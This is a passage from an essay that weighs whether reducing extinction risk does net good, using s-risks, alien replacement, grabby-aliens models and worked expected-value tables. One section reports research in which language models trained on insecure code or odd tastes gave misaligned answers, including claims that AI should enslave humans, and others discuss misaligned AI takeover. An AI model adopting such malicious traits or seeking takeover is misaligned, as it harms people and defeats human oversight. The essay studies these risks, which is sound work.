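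80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, guesses in its profile *S-risks* that outcomes worse than extinction have a "very low" likelihood, much lower than extinction itself. It reasons that people will have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. It adds that the likelihood is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing s-risks. DiGiovanni also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but considers them neglected enough that work on them could still be especially valuable.

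According to *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. This claim and 80,000 Hours' guess could both be right, despite appearing to conflict, because they use different definitions. The paper is about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which could happen within a mostly happy future, whereas 80,000 Hours' guess is about futures worse than extinction and so bears more directly on the sign of H.

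"Comparable to extinction" is also very imprecise. In Aird's database, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent among forecasters on the website Metaculus in 2019, and 19 per cent at a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. With k at 10 and b at 50 per cent, survival would be good if the worst future had a probability of 1 per cent, but bad if it had a probability of 19 per cent. Even agreement between estimates would be weak evidence, since Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

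More recent work has not produced a firmer figure. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), on malicious traits in AI systems, that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so it looks for research that would be useful in many scenarios. All of these are judgements, not measurements, by a few people who have thought about the question.

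### Malevolent leaders

DiGiovanni's evidence that cruel people may be unusually inclined to seek power comes partly from work by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020) on the "Dark Tetrad" of personality traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. A leader with these traits who used AI to lock in his rule could cause suffering indefinitely.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1 per cent of people have these traits strongly and are five times as likely as others to reach the top. About 5 per cent of top leaders would then have them. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one leader will gain permanent control of the future, and a 10 per cent chance that a malevolent one would use it to create suffering on a cosmic scale, the risk of that suffering is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.025 per cent. With k at 1,000, this is below the break-even chance if b is 50 per cent, but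 five times the break-even chance if b is 5 per cent.

Keeping such people out of power is difficult partly because they are hard to recognise. *What is malevolence*, an essay on defining and measuring these traits, points out that malevolence comes in degrees and can coexist with moral convictions. A cruel leader may sincerely believe his victims deserve what he does to them.

Many people without these traits also want wrongdoers to suffer more than deterrence requires. DiGiovanni notes that this wish appears throughout history, so it may well last, and that hostility towards outsiders can strengthen it. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, cites religious believers who have accepted the eternal torture of most of humanity as just. He also thinks human biology limits how extreme such attitudes can become, since it is hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as physically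 possible, though an AI system might not have this limit.

### Near misses in alignment

Tomasik uses the term "near miss" for an AI system whose goals almost match human values. Such a system would place great value on minds and might create enormous numbers of them in a terrible state, whereas a system whose only goal was making paperclips would value minds only as a means to that goal.

In his simplest case, an AI system has a perfect description of what humans value, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The system then fills every galaxy it can reach with what people most abhor. DiGiovanni describes a similar but harmless error in a 2019 experiment. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximise them instead.

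Tomasik's other case is milder and perhaps a little more realistic. People ask an AI system to create as many happy creatures as possible, but it works from a slightly wrong definition of happiness, so the creatures live with severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer far less than in the sign-flip case, because the system isn't optimizing for suffering.

If nobody did any alignment research, the risk of a near miss would be close to zero, since nobody would be aiming AI at human values. It would also be zero if the research succeeded perfectly. The risk must peak somewhere in between, so more alignment research increases it before the peak and reduces it afterwards, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

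Tomasik also gives an example in which even a remote chance of a near miss matters. He assumes the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI system the goal of preventing suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while an error that reversed the goal could make the system produce the maximum. On these numbers, giving the system this goal would increase expected suffering if the chance of a reversal were above one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether the conclusion is true. Someone who also values happiness has more to gain from alignment, because an indifferent AI system would create hardly any happiness.

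Engineers could reduce the risk of a near miss by having independent teams specify the goals and check them against one another, which should catch an error as crude as a missing minus sign. A near-miss system might also retain enough human values to avoid the worst agonies, whereas an indifferent one would simulate a creature being tortured if the results were useful. Or the near-miss system might have a mistaken concept of sentience and create few minds that can feel. Tomasik doesn't think near misses are obviously worse overall than indifferent AI. He suggests that people worried about near misses should study how to avoid them, which would probably achieve more than changing the total amount of alignment research.

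Today's language models also get their values from training rather than from a written list with a sign that could flip, so the closest evidence comes from training that goes wrong. In a *Nature* paper summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Jan Betley and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases, including malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. In an earlier version of the work, the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the code as being for a computer security class. Anders Cairns Woodruff later found that training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture led to misaligned answers about 16 per cent of the time.

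The Center on Long-Term Risk's explanation is that models learn bundles of traits from human writing, so reinforcing one trait can bring out the others. If that is right, a model that has learned what people consider good has also learned what they consider evil, and a small change in training can bring out the latter. That makes near misses more credible than the sign-flip story does. But the researchers chose the training data themselves and mostly measured what the models wrote. The models trained on insecure code also behaved inconsistently, sometimes acting as if they were aligned. None of this shows that an AI system would keep a malicious goal for centuries.

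### How reducing existential risk changes the odds

Incidental and agential s-risks require a technological civilisation, so anything that helps one survive makes them more likely. Suppose futures under human control have a 1 per cent chance of turning out worse than extinction, futures under misaligned AI have a 2 per cent chance, and a pandemic that kills everyone leaves no chance. Cutting the risk of such a pandemic by one percentage point then raises the chance of the worst futures by 0.01 of a percentage point. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point lowers that chance by the same amount, because a future under human control replaces a more dangerous one under misaligned AI.

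DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect misaligned AI to be more dangerous. It might run huge numbers of suffering minds as part of its planning, and it might be more prone to starting destructive conflicts. Preventing a takeover would also leave people in a better position to think before they settle space.

But he doubts that alignment research is robustly good for reducing s-risks, because it also affects futures that humans would have controlled anyway. It could help malicious operators, or result in an AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong, instead of one whose goals are far from them. People might also use aligned AI to spread sentient life without preventing the suffering in it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly argues that AI aligned with present values could lock in today's neglect of suffering.

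In the example, suppose humans would control 90 per cent of futures anyway, and alignment research raises the chance of the worst outcome in those futures from 1 to 1.02 per cent. That adds 0.018 of a percentage point to the overall chance, more than the 0.01 that preventing takeovers removes. Nobody can forecast a change as small as 0.02 of a percentage point, so the overall effect of general alignment research on the worst futures is unclear.

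Narrower work looks safer. According to *A Case for Model Persona Research*, preventing malicious traits in AI systems probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk would rather a misaligned AI system be indifferent than malicious, and someone who cares mainly about extinction has no reason to object. The organisation's *2025 Plans* include studying when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risk, which suggests that even specialists do not find the answer obvious.

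### Whether these scenarios are too speculative

Critics can compare the argument from s-risks to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises to repay an infinite sum. If any chance of an infinite sum is worth taking, the victim has to pay. The break-even rule can be abused in the same way, since any probability, however small, meets the threshold if k is large enough. One defence is to ignore extremely small probabilities.

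The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that this defence may be sensible, but argues that s-risks are too likely for it to apply. Tyranny, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. Technology adds new ways to cause it, and a larger population adds potential victims. An s-risk could also come about in many separate ways. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1 per cent.

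The last argument is weaker than it looks. The routes are not independent, because most of them need a civilisation that survives and settles space. There are also many routes to very good futures, so counting routes raises b as well as w. And adding up ten guesses only produces another guess. The argument does establish that refuting one scenario, for instance by showing that digital minds can't feel, would leave others possible.

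Defenders of the standard argument also have little basis for dismissing a one-in-a-thousand chance as too small, since they multiply astronomical populations by reductions in risk of 10⁻⁸. They can fairly demand evidence for that estimate. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) concedes that individual scenarios tend to be highly speculative. He proposes studying conditions that would make many s-risks more likely or worse, much as disaster planners study weak governance without predicting a particular flood.

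Another objection is that hardly anybody wants suffering for its own sake, which is also the core of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for optimism. But incidental s-risks, threats and failed attempts to create happy minds don't require anybody to want it. Retribution does, but many people want retribution. The objection is stronger against the futures with the highest k, because filling galaxies with the worst possible pain would take an agent that was trying to do so.

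How reassuring that is depends on the weight we give suffering. The civilisation that spends 1 per cent of its resources on miserable workers could exist without anyone in it being cruel. With a weight of 10, its k was 0.1, so it would have to be ten times as likely as the best future to make survival bad. With a weight of 1,000, it would need to be only a tenth as likely as the best future.

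## Asking who would settle space if humanity did not

Most of the break-even calculations for the worst futures valued extinction at 0. That is right only if the space humanity would have settled stays empty. AI systems, a later species from Earth, or aliens might settle it instead. Extinction would then affect who settles it more than whether anyone does.

This possibility, called replacement, makes saving humanity less valuable in an optimist's view. If the replacement would certainly arrive and do just as well as humanity, saving humanity gains nothing in the long run, though it still spares the eight billion people alive now. For a pessimist, replacement can make saving humanity good rather than bad, because even a bad human future is better than a worse replacement.

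### How much worse the replacement must be

DiGiovanni gives the condition under which a pessimist should still want humanity to survive. Let a human future be worth −h. Let p be the probability that somebody else settles the region if humanity dies out, and let their settlement be x times as bad as ours. Then H is −h, W is −pxh, and

H − W = h(px − 1).

Survival is better only if px > 1, where p is the chance that others would settle space in humanity's place and x is how many times as bad as humans they would be. If p is 25 per cent, they would have to be more than four times as bad.

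Latecomers would also reach less, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of range. If they reach only a share s of the region, the condition becomes psx > 1. With p at 25 per cent and s at one half, x has to exceed 8. But s falls slowly with delay, so whether anyone arrives matters much more than when. A civilisation that set out ten billion years from now, at 80 per cent of the speed of light, could still reach about 15 per cent of the volume open to one leaving today. If the reachable volume shrinks at a constant percentage rate, a delay of 100 million years puts about 2 per cent of the region out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 17 per cent.

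Brauner and Grosse-Holz split x into how much worse the others' ratio of good to bad would be and how much good and bad they would create in total. A pessimist might expect 40 units of good and 60 of bad from humanity, for a net value of −20. Aliens with half that ratio and the same total would produce 25 and 75, or −50, so x is 2.5. But aliens whose goals have little to do with anything we care about might create only a fifth as much of both as those aliens, 5 and 15, or −10. Then x is 0.5, and the condition fails even if replacement is certain.

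An optimist who expects 60 units of good and 40 of bad from humanity could come to value human survival either more or less. If the aliens' ratio of good to bad were half of ours, with the same total, they would produce about 43 units of good and 57 of bad. The bad would outweigh the good, so she should value human survival more than before. If their ratio were only a fifth lower than ours, they would produce about 55 and 45, and she should value it less. Using what they call a best guess about the numbers, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should become considerably less negative about preventing extinction and optimists moderately less positive.

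### AI systems and later species

An AI system that wiped out humanity could probably settle space, and it would lose almost no time. If p is 90 per cent and s is 1, x only has to exceed about 1.1. If something else killed humanity, AI systems might survive, but only if they could already run mines, power stations and chip factories without people.

Another technological species could evolve on Earth only while the planet stays habitable. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use a figure of about 1.1 billion more years for complex life. If the average wait for another technological species is 200 million years, one will almost certainly appear in that time. The chance falls to about 67 per cent if the average wait is a billion years, and to about 10 per cent if it is ten billion.

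The small mammals that survived the dinosaurs took only 66 million years to evolve into humans, which suggests a short wait for another intelligent species if humans went extinct. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, considers it plausible that evolution tends towards greater intelligence. If it does, the main loss from human extinction for an optimist might be the delay in settling space, even in a universe without aliens.

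### Grabby aliens

The main evidence about aliens who settle space is that the sky looks empty and that humans appeared when they did. Hanson and colleagues based a model on these two facts.

The argument begins with hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the sun. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear long after today, which makes humans look strangely early.

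Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. They define "grabby" civilisations as ones that keep expanding at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until another such civilisation displaces them. No independent civilisation like ours can arise inside such a region, so any that sees an empty sky must have arisen early, before grabby civilisations filled the universe.

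The model needs three inputs:

- **The number of hard steps.** Hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, whatever their difficulty. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests around 12 steps, while the 1.1 billion years remaining suggest about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They treat humanity's date as a typical starting date for one, whether or not humanity ever becomes grabby.
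- **How fast they expand.** We see none, which suggests that they are fast. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at 80 per cent of the speed of light, its light would reach us only 250 million years before its settlers did. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to notice it. (Both figures ignore the expansion of the universe.)

Hanson and colleagues estimate from these inputs that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet such a civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) puts the meeting roughly a billion years away. If these estimates are right, human extinction would leave our region empty only temporarily.

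In the model, quiet civilisations, which never expand, could be far more common than grabby ones. But to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, we have to assume that fewer than about one in ten thousand civilisations becomes grabby. Anyone who thinks quiet aliens are common should therefore doubt that humanity will settle space.

One weak point is the assumption that we would notice expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that civilisations may spread without looking very different from afar, which would make an empty sky weaker evidence about their speed or distance. Hanson and colleagues also consider a version of this, and predict that astronomers would then find long circular arcs where the civilisations' regions end. The argument from earliness is also weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars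 can't support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life has to follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of the problems that such stars cause.

### Why estimates disagree so much

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reached a very different view in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the absence of any sign of aliens. Earlier writers had multiplied single best guesses for factors such as the number of habitable planets and the chance that life begins. Sandberg and colleagues used a full range of uncertainty for each factor and found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

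Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a typical galaxy holds 1,000 civilisations and a 90 per cent chance that it holds practically none. The average is 100 per galaxy, but a typical galaxy is most likely to be practically empty. An empty sky would then need no special explanation, and p for aliens could be low.

Tristan Cook started from similar uncertainty in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and asked how our own existence should change it. The answer depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of observers like us that it implies. If we start with equal credence in a universe with a thousand civilisations like ours and a universe with one, we should then favour the first by a thousand to one. Under the self-sampling assumption,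 we reason as if we were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, so a hypothesis doesn't gain credence just because it implies more observers.

Using the first rule, Cook finds less than a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Using the second, with the same group of observers that Hanson and colleagues implicitly chose, he finds an 85 per cent chance. That figure falls to 64 per cent under more generous starting assumptions about life and rises to 92 per cent under less generous ones. So he could not reproduce their conclusion that grabby aliens are on their way. But his result depends heavily on whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, grabby aliens become likely under the second rule as well.

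Critics of the self-indication assumption object that it lets a philosopher become almost certain that the universe is crowded without making any astronomical observations. But Finnveden, who did an earlier calculation of this kind in 2019, and Cook both show that some altruists should act as if the universe were crowded even if they reject the assumption. If the universe is vast and civilisations are common, many exact copies of us face the same choice. Under evidential decision theory, we should consider what our choice indicates as well as what it causes, and it indicates what the copies will choose. If a thousand copies make the same decision, it matters a thousand times as much to someone who cares about total welfare. This argument fails under causal decision theory, where only the effects of our own choice count.

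Riché used both calculations to estimate how much of humanity's share of space other civilisations would settle if humanity never did. On Finnveden's more conservative figures, Earth's settlers would arrive first in only 5 per cent of the space they could reach, and others would eventually settle 64 per cent of that in humanity's absence. About 1.8 per cent of the reachable universe would therefore be settled only because of humanity. On Cook's figures, others would settle 84 per cent of humanity's share. Under causal decision theory, Riché finds the claim that others would settle most of that share "mostly incorrect".

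These percentages allow for late arrival, so they can stand in for p × s. The table adds an illustrative figure of 10 per cent for someone who rejects evidential reasoning and suspects that we are alone. The last three columns give the value of human survival to an optimist, on a scale where 1 is its value if the region would otherwise stay empty.

| Share of humanity's region that others would settle | How many times as bad they must be for a pessimist to favour survival | Optimist's stakes if others do equally well | If others do half as well | If others do as much harm as humans do good |
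|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 64% | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.64 |
| 84% | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.84 |

The 84 per cent is an average that gives extra weight to worlds where our choices have many copies, not an ordinary forecast about aliens. The gap between the first row and the last comes more from a dispute about how to reason than from astronomy, and better telescopes may never settle that dispute.

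Riché adds several corrections. A later species from Earth would raise the share. So would wider uncertainty about how common civilisations are, as long as the added uncertainty is spread evenly around one civilisation per reachable universe. But stars burn out and other resources decay, so late arrivals would find less to use.

### Whether others would have better values

The optimist's stakes fall to about a sixth only if other civilisations would do roughly as much good with the space as humans would. Riché calls this assumption the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*.

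Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect others to do worse by our values, because what we would value after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. Several early readers of their essay disagreed, and expected their reflected values not to depend on anything specifically human. Paul Christiano thinks a human civilisation rebuilt after a collapse would keep most of its altruistic potential, because he expects civilisations that go on reflecting to reach very good values, and because he cares directly about what others would value on reflection. Both reasons seem to apply to aliens too, at least those that reflect.

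DiGiovanni points out that humanity is our only example of a civilization. Human history includes widening moral concern as well as factory farming and genocide, and humans are more prone to planned aggression than other primates. Aliens should have about as much impartial concern as we do if it grows out of cooperation and rational reflection, but they may have less if ours grew out of accidents of human culture. Aliens might also be better at avoiding disasters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine intelligent ants that coordinate so well that they never lose control of their AI, but don't think such specific guesses are robust.

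AI successors raise the separate question of whether we could hand over the future to them without much regret. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system that meets this test a good successor, and says a system might deserve moral consideration without being one. He thinks some unaligned systems could be good successors. One possible way to create them is to simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation, whose members would have had to learn to live together much as humans did. Handing the future to them would be roughly like handing it to aliens.

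The opposing case is that developers are unlikely to produce such a system by accident. An AI trained to complete tasks has no history of raising children or living among equals, so it might ignore the welfare of the digital minds it uses as tools, or fill space with machines that feel nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would prefer a future shaped by human values.

That argument is strong for optimists but weaker for pessimists. If misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans, as DiGiovanni tentatively suggests, then x is just below 1, and human survival would not be better even if replacement were certain.

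### Rescuing beings who suffer elsewhere

If animals already suffer on other planets, human settlers might help them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimated whether this help would outweigh the suffering that settlers would cause on purpose, but they call their estimate a set of wild guesses.

1. There is a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally.
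2. In that case, a quarter of altruistic spending goes towards relieving what is bad for them. The expected fraction is therefore 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent.
3. For every unit that future agents spend on creating suffering, they spend 40 altruistically.
4. Relieving suffering and creating it are equally efficient.

Five per cent of 40 is 2, so settlers relieve two units of suffering for each one they create. DiGiovanni accepts every step except the third, where he thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume. At that ratio, settlers relieve only half a unit for each one they create, which reverses the conclusion because the break-even ratio is 20 to 1.

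His reason is that the agents who spread furthest will probably want more life, and may think that creating it helps. Brian Tomasik has a similar fear about a much stranger case. If physical processes themselves matter morally, he expects future people to make them livelier, whereas he would want fewer of them.

Neither ratio rests on data. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe their result as an upper bound, since settlers might run out of suffering to relieve. They also assume that what settlers do for themselves leaves existing beings no better or worse off on average, but it could affect them greatly, for instance if settlers dismantle planets for materials and end the wildlife on them.

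Replacement also reduces the value of rescue, because help from humans counts in H − W only if the beings would otherwise have gone without it. If others would settle 84 per cent of our region anyway, they would also reach most of the animals in it, and human survival would help those animals only if humans were kinder than the other settlers. Rescue matters most if simple life is common and spacefaring civilisations are rare.

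### Conflict when civilisations meet

Civilisations that meet in space could fight for the same reasons that rival AI systems might. Since humanity's neighbours would meet one another even if humanity died out, only the conflict that humanity adds counts against its survival. If wars between two neighbours would cause 20 units of suffering, and humanity's presence would raise this to 30, human survival adds 10. Humanity could also reduce conflict by keeping two hostile neighbours apart.

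War also affects how much weight to give crowded worlds. Cook models a fight in which the winner takes everything it could have reached without rivals and the others lose all they have. Such fights destroy resources on average. If they are very likely, an altruist who cares about total welfare should act as if there were no grabby neighbours, because decisions matter more in worlds where humanity keeps what it settles.

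Some dangers could reach beyond the civilisations that cause them. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) discusses vacuum decay, a theoretical change in the state of empty space that an extremely energetic experiment might start. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. He also worries about self-replicating weapons. He quotes Toby Ord's point that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries of such risk every century. JordanStone's credence that any of these dangers could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from 20 to 70 per cent depending on the day.

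Humanity could limit the danger by staying at home or restricting what its colonies may do, but if aliens exist, it would also have to police species with which it shares no history, or reach agreements with them. For someone who thinks alien civilisations are good, human expansion therefore has a downside that W doesn't include, because it adds another source of accidents that could destroy them. This downside is small if thousands of other civilisations already run the same risks.

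### Cooperation without contact

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that civilisations could benefit one another even if no signal could pass between them. Suppose humanity can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what a distant civilisation values, and the distant civilisation has the matching choice. Each gets three units if both serve the other, but only one if both serve themselves.

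Under causal decision theory, humanity should serve itself, since nothing it does can affect the other side. Under evidential decision theory, if both sides reason similarly enough, humanity's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other side will too. Oesterheld concludes that we should give some weight to the values of distant agents who reason as we do.

Cooperation with distant agents would make human survival more valuable, because a civilisation that settles space can offer them far more than one that dies out. This might matter even to someone who cares only about suffering. If humans respected those agents' wish for flourishing civilisations, that would be evidence that the agents reduce suffering where they are. But nobody knows what they want, or whether human reasoning is similar enough to theirs for human choices to be evidence of what they do.

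This relies on the same kind of evidential reasoning that raised the share others would settle to 84 per cent. Anyone who uses that reasoning to argue that humanity is replaceable should also consider what humanity could gain through cooperation if it survived.

Bostrom develops a related idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He suggests that powerful beings, such as alien superintelligences or whoever might be simulating our world, may already exist and have norms about how newcomers should behave. He calls them the "cosmic host" and thinks we should want any superintelligence we build to respect those norms. The host might welcome another civilisation, or it might prefer that an untrustworthy one never leave its planet. Unless we have evidence about its preferences, the idea gives us no clear reason to value human survival more or less.

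## Adding the considerations up

So far we have calculated the effect of each factor separately, holding everything else fixed. To judge whether reducing extinction risk does net good, we have to combine the factors in one sum. The sum below uses invented numbers to show how the factors fit together, and is not an estimate of the actual future.

### One calculation, five totals

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 50 per cent chance of a good future worth +100, a 40 per cent chance of a middling one worth +5 and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −100. If humanity dies out, space stays empty, so W is 0. Then H is 50 + 2 − 10 = +42, and H − W is also +42.

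Now make four changes, keeping each one when adding the next:

- Count suffering in the terrible future five times as much, so that this future is worth −500.
- Count animals and digital minds, which lowers the middling future from +5 to −10.
- Allow a 50 per cent chance that somebody else would settle the region if humanity didn't, with results worth −20. W becomes −10.
- Assume that these latecomers could reach only 30 per cent of the region. W becomes −3.

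| Total after each change | Good future | Middling future | Terrible future | H | W | H − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | +50 | +2 | −10 | +42 | 0 | +42 |
| Suffering weighted fivefold | +50 | +2 | −50 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Animals and digital minds counted | +50 | −4 | −50 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Others might settle space | +50 | −4 | −50 | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| They reach only 30% of it | +50 | −4 | −50 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

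No single factor determines whether reducing existential risk does net good. If we start from the first estimate and change only the weight on suffering, survival is still worth +2. If we change only the treatment of animals and digital minds, it is worth +36. Survival comes out bad only if we make both changes, and then whether reducing the risk does good depends on who else might settle space and how much of it they could reach.

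Stopping at any row gives false confidence, because the argument can look complete there. Extinction looks like the better outcome after the third row and the worse one after the fourth. Even after the fifth row, the sum leaves out wars between AI systems, the rescue of beings elsewhere and the side effects of the work. By the last row's total, an effort that cut extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point would do 0.001 of harm, so a side effect worth +0.002 would make it good overall.

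The sign keeps flipping here because +50 and −50 almost cancel. Someone who puts the terrible future at 1 per cent and the good one at 59 per cent gets +60, +56, +50, +60 and +53 for the same five rows, so the later considerations change the size of the answer but not its sign.

### Factors that move together

The sum also treats its inputs as independent, though they often change together. Moral concern is the clearest case. If it widens to include digital minds, it will probably reach animals too, and this wider concern should make the terrible future less likely.

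Suppose concern widens, so that the middling future returns to +5 and 5 percentage points of probability move from the terrible future to the good one, leaving the terrible one at 5 per cent. The last row becomes 55 + 2 − 25 + 3 = +35. If concern narrows by as much, the middling future falls to −25, the chance of the terrible one rises to 15 per cent, and the total is 45 − 10 − 75 + 3 = −37. The two cases still average −1, but the situation is closer to an even chance of a large gain or a large loss than to a near balance. Varying only the value of the middling future would hide this, because the totals would then range only from −7 to +5.

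People disagree about how closely a good future for humans is linked to a good future for other sentient beings. The Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, scheduled a debate on the question for March 2026. *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) gives the draft statement that a world where AI goes well for humans will by default go well for other sentient beings too. If that is false, the values in the first column of the table are too high. Suppose that in half of the "good" futures people flourish while their digital workers suffer, and that such a future is worth −50. The column's contribution then falls from +50 to +12.5, and the last row falls from −1 to −38.5.

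The weight on suffering also links the inputs, because the middling future and the latecomers' future contain suffering too, although the table applies the weight only to the terrible future. If the middling future's −10 consists of 20 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and the latecomers' −20 consists of 10 and 30, then with a weight of 5 they are worth −130 and −140. H is then 50 − 52 − 50 = −52. If the latecomers reach the whole region, W is −70 and survival is better by 18. If they reach 30 per cent of it, W is −21 and survival is worse by 31. The latecomers' reach matters seven times as much as it did in the table, because their future is now worth −140 instead of −20.

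Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the factors are linked. Suppose a careful society would create a billion digital minds with an average welfare of +0.5, a careless one would create ten billion at −0.5, and the two are equally likely. The average population is 5.5 billion and the average of the two welfare levels is zero, so multiplying the averages gives zero. The correct expected total is half of +0.5 billion plus half of −5 billion, or −2.25 billion.

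### Checking the inputs

Varying each input shows which ones matter. The table starts from the last row of the sum, where H − W is −1. When the chance of the terrible future changes, the chance of the good one changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Value used | H − W is zero at | Range tried | H − W across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on suffering in the terrible future | 5 | 4.9 | 1 to 10 | +39 to −51 |
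| Chance of the terrible future | 10% | 9.8% | 5% to 20% | +29 to −61 |
| Value of the middling future | −10 | −7.5 | +5 to −25 | +5 to −7 |
| Chance that others would settle space | 50% | 67% | 10% to 90% | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Share of the region they could reach | 30% | 40% | 0 to 100% | −4 to +6 |

The total starts so close to zero that any of the five inputs can change its sign. Only the weight on suffering and the chance of the terrible future can move it far from zero.

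Unfortunately, these inputs also have the least evidence behind them. We can't learn from observation how much suffering should count, and the chance of a terrible future comes from the guesses of a few people. Biologists can count birds and astronomers can calculate how much of the universe a latecomer could reach, but with the numbers used here, those facts matter less.

The record of long-range forecasting, some of which Kruus collects in *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), doesn't help. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. The International Monetary Fund's main economic forecasts extend two years ahead, and some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead. One could reply that optimists don't rely only on trends. They also argue that agents pursue what they value more often than what they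 abhor, and this claim about motives might hold at any date. Kruus allows for arguments of this kind but doubts that a principle of human behaviour will stay valid over millions of years.

*An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* lists 15 things that a verdict on existential risk depends on, the last being how to weigh the others. According to the essay, nobody can combine them without judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Two equally able people with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake the other could point to. That seems right at least about how much weight to give suffering.

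It is easy to count the same suffering twice, because it can enter the sum under several headings. Suppose we set the chance of the terrible future at 10 per cent partly because digital workers might suffer in vast numbers, and then lower the value of the middling future for the same reason. If the second adjustment only repeats the first, the middling future should go back to +5, which raises the total from −1 to +5. An AI takeover can also be counted twice, in H as a terrible human future and in W as a replacement for humanity. The weight of 5 also double counts if the −100 already includes how bad people find such suffering.

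Wishful thinking can also bias every input in the same direction. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* raises the possibility that evolution favoured hope about the distant future whether or not it was accurate. We can test for this bias by imagining that the total had the opposite sign. If we would then have rechecked the inputs, but didn't this time, we have been checking only the answers we don't like.

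Pessimists are also biased, because a dictator who tortures copies of his enemies is easier to picture and remember than a trillion people having a pleasant afternoon. Someone who has spent a week listing ways the future could go terribly should spend about as long listing ways it could go wonderfully before assigning probabilities.

### What others have concluded

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judged their arguments together rather than combining them into one number. Their verdict on efforts to reduce extinction risk ranges from neutral on some consequentialist views to extremely positive on others.

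The argument from future agents' preferences, the comparison with other settlers and the hope of rescuing beings elsewhere all assume that human values will turn out fairly well, so they are less independent than they look. If those values turn out badly, all three arguments weaken.

DiGiovanni concludes that the expected value isn't robustly positive, which is a weaker claim than that it is negative. He grants that reducing extinction risk is probably good by the standards of a utilitarian who cares about only one kind of value and doesn't give suffering much more weight than happiness. In the worked example, lowering the weight on suffering from 5 to 1 changes the last row from −1 to +39, so much of the dispute could come from that weight. But he also expects more suffering from future agents than Brauner and Grosse-Holz do, so the weight doesn't explain the whole dispute.

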